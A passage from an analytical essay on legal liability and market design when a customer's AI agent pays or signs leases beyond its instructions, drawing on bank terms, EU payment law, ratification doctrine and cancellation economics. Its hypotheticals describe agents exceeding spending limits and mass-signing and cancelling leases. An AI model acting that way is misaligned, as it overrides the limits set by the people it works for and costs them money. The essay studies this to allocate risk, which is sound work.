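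Since November 24, Wells Fargo's terms have treated transactions by a customer's AI agent as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). Several of the largest American banks have tightened their terms in the same way (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). Federal law doesn't let a bank make consumers waive their rights over electronic transfers, so these terms probably matter most where those rights are unclear. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether banks are shifting losses unfairly. A New York enforcement attorney quoted in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) would make AI providers pay when their software exceeds its instructions. That seems fairer than charging the bank, which had no control over the agent,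 or the customer, who set a limit and expected the agent to follow it.

Under EU law, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, as Ashurst notes. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to turn on whether the user authorized the particular payee, amount and timing. For the British rules, Pinsent Masons suggests first checking whether the user authorized the agent at all, then whether each payment stayed within the limits. The $900 sofa passes both checks, but the $1,200 sofa fails the second. That would give a European tenant a better argument than an American one, though Freshfields (2026) noted in May that there was no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds its spending limit.

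If a payment is unauthorized, the bank must refund the customer before any dispute over fault is settled. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish bank customer who lost about €700 after entering her login on a fake website. The court ruled on October 15 that the bank had to refund her immediately, even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. The bank could then try to recover the money from her, but would have to prove gross negligence. It could withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspected her of fraud. A tenant who gave an AI agent a bank login might likewise get a quick refund and later be sued by the bank, but only if the payment counts as unauthorized.

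New EU payment rules would add a refund for people tricked by someone posing as their bank. Payments to other impostors would still count as "authorized", and so would the payment for the sofa. The member states' governments backed the rules 27 to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's final vote is due on December 14 and that the rules apply 21 months after they enter into force.

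### Deals that wait for approval

An agent can avoid many of these disputes by making a deal that isn't final. In English practice, negotiators write "subject to contract" on an offer to show that neither side is bound until both sign a formal agreement. A tenant's agent could put the phrase in every message. But the protection can disappear if people behave as if they had a deal. In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), the UK Supreme Court found a binding contract between two companies that had never signed the final document, because they had agreed the important terms and gone ahead with the work. A tenant who moves in while the lease is still "subject to contract" runs a similar risk. The landlord can also take a better offer at any time before signing.

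Similarly, a state's representative can sign a treaty *ad referendum*, meaning subject to their government's confirmation. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, confirmation turns this into a full signature. The convention also has a rule on secret limits, similar to the one in the tenant and landlord example. If a government restricts its representative's power to agree to a treaty, it can't later rely on that restriction unless it told the other negotiating states before the representative agreed.

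Many treaties also need a legislature's approval, so people who took no part in the talks decide whether to accept the result. The United States Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles although President Wilson had helped negotiate it in person. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that such a vote can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the people at home won't accept less. The vote can also make a deal impossible. A tenant's agent that says "my client has to approve anything above $1,950" gains some of the same leverage, but reveals the highest rent it can accept without asking.

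When a union's bargaining committee reaches a tentative agreement, the union explains it to members, who then vote on the whole package. Members can use this vote to overrule their leaders. In September 2024, almost 95% of voting machinists at Boeing rejected an agreement that their leaders had recommended, and they went on strike. They rejected a second offer in October and accepted a third in November, with 59% in favor.

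But the final contract also covered the 41% who voted against it. A union vote can't show that every worker consented to the terms. The majority's authority comes from rules for choosing a representative and making decisions together, which apply even to workers who would have chosen differently. If one AI agent negotiated lease renewals for forty tenants and they voted 24 to 16 to accept, the sixteen would normally be bound only if they had agreed beforehand to follow the majority.

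The voters also need to know the facts. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that company law lets stockholders approve otherwise disloyal conduct, but only through "knowing and uncoerced assent" after full disclosure. If the tenants' agent earned a commission from the landlord and nobody told the tenants, even a unanimous vote wouldn't excuse it.

### What a right to cancel costs

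A tenant would like to be able to cancel any lease their agent signs, but the landlord needs to know when to stop showing the apartment. A right to cancel costs the landlord money, which they will try to recover in the rent.

Suppose every tenant may cancel within 14 days, and each cancellation costs the landlord $1,000 in lost rent and advertising. To break even, the landlord must raise the monthly rent of the tenants who stay by

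r = qc / (n(1 − q))

where q is the share of tenants who cancel, c is the cost of a cancellation and n is the length of the lease in months. For a one-year lease with 10% canceling, r = 0.1 × $1,000 / (12 × 0.9), or about $9. A deposit that the tenant loses by canceling reduces c.

| Share who cancel | Extra monthly rent, no deposit | Extra monthly rent, $400 deposit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $9 | $6 |
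| 30% | $36 | $21 |
| 80% | $333 | $200 |

The cost rises steeply because more cancellations leave fewer tenants to pay for them. The last row shows what would happen if every tenant's agent signed five leases and canceled four, which software can do in minutes. A platform offering a right to cancel should therefore limit each tenant to one live lease, or make the deposit large enough that holding several isn't worthwhile.

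Suppose the tenant has a 10% chance of catching a $1,200 mistake in the lease, so a right to cancel is worth $120 to them. If 10% of tenants cancel, the right raises this tenant's expected rent over the year by $100, so it is just worth having. If other people's agents raise the share of tenants who cancel to 30%, the right costs this tenant about $386, which is more than it is worth. Reviewing the lease before the agent signs would catch the same mistakes and cost the landlord almost nothing.

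A short delay before a deal becomes binding can therefore be a good substitute for a long right to cancel. Similarly, under the new EU payment rules, an increase to a spending limit made by app or phone takes effect after four hours by default, which gives the customer time to notice fraud. An app could apply the same delay when a tenant raises the maximum rent. But a tenant who sleeps through the delay hasn't approved anything, and an app that records "no objection received" as approval makes the mistake that ratification law avoids.

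Insurance leaves the lease in place and compensates the tenant for the loss. If agents break their mandates in 2% of leases at an average cost of $2,000, the fair premium is $40 per lease, plus the insurer's expenses. The landlord can rely on the deal, and careful tenants don't pay for others who change their minds. But it is far easier for an insurer to check whether the agent exceeded a written limit than whether it misjudged the tenant's taste, so a policy would probably exclude the exit fee in Offer A. The agent's supplier should buy the insurance, because the supplier can reduce the premium by building an agent that breaks fewer limits.
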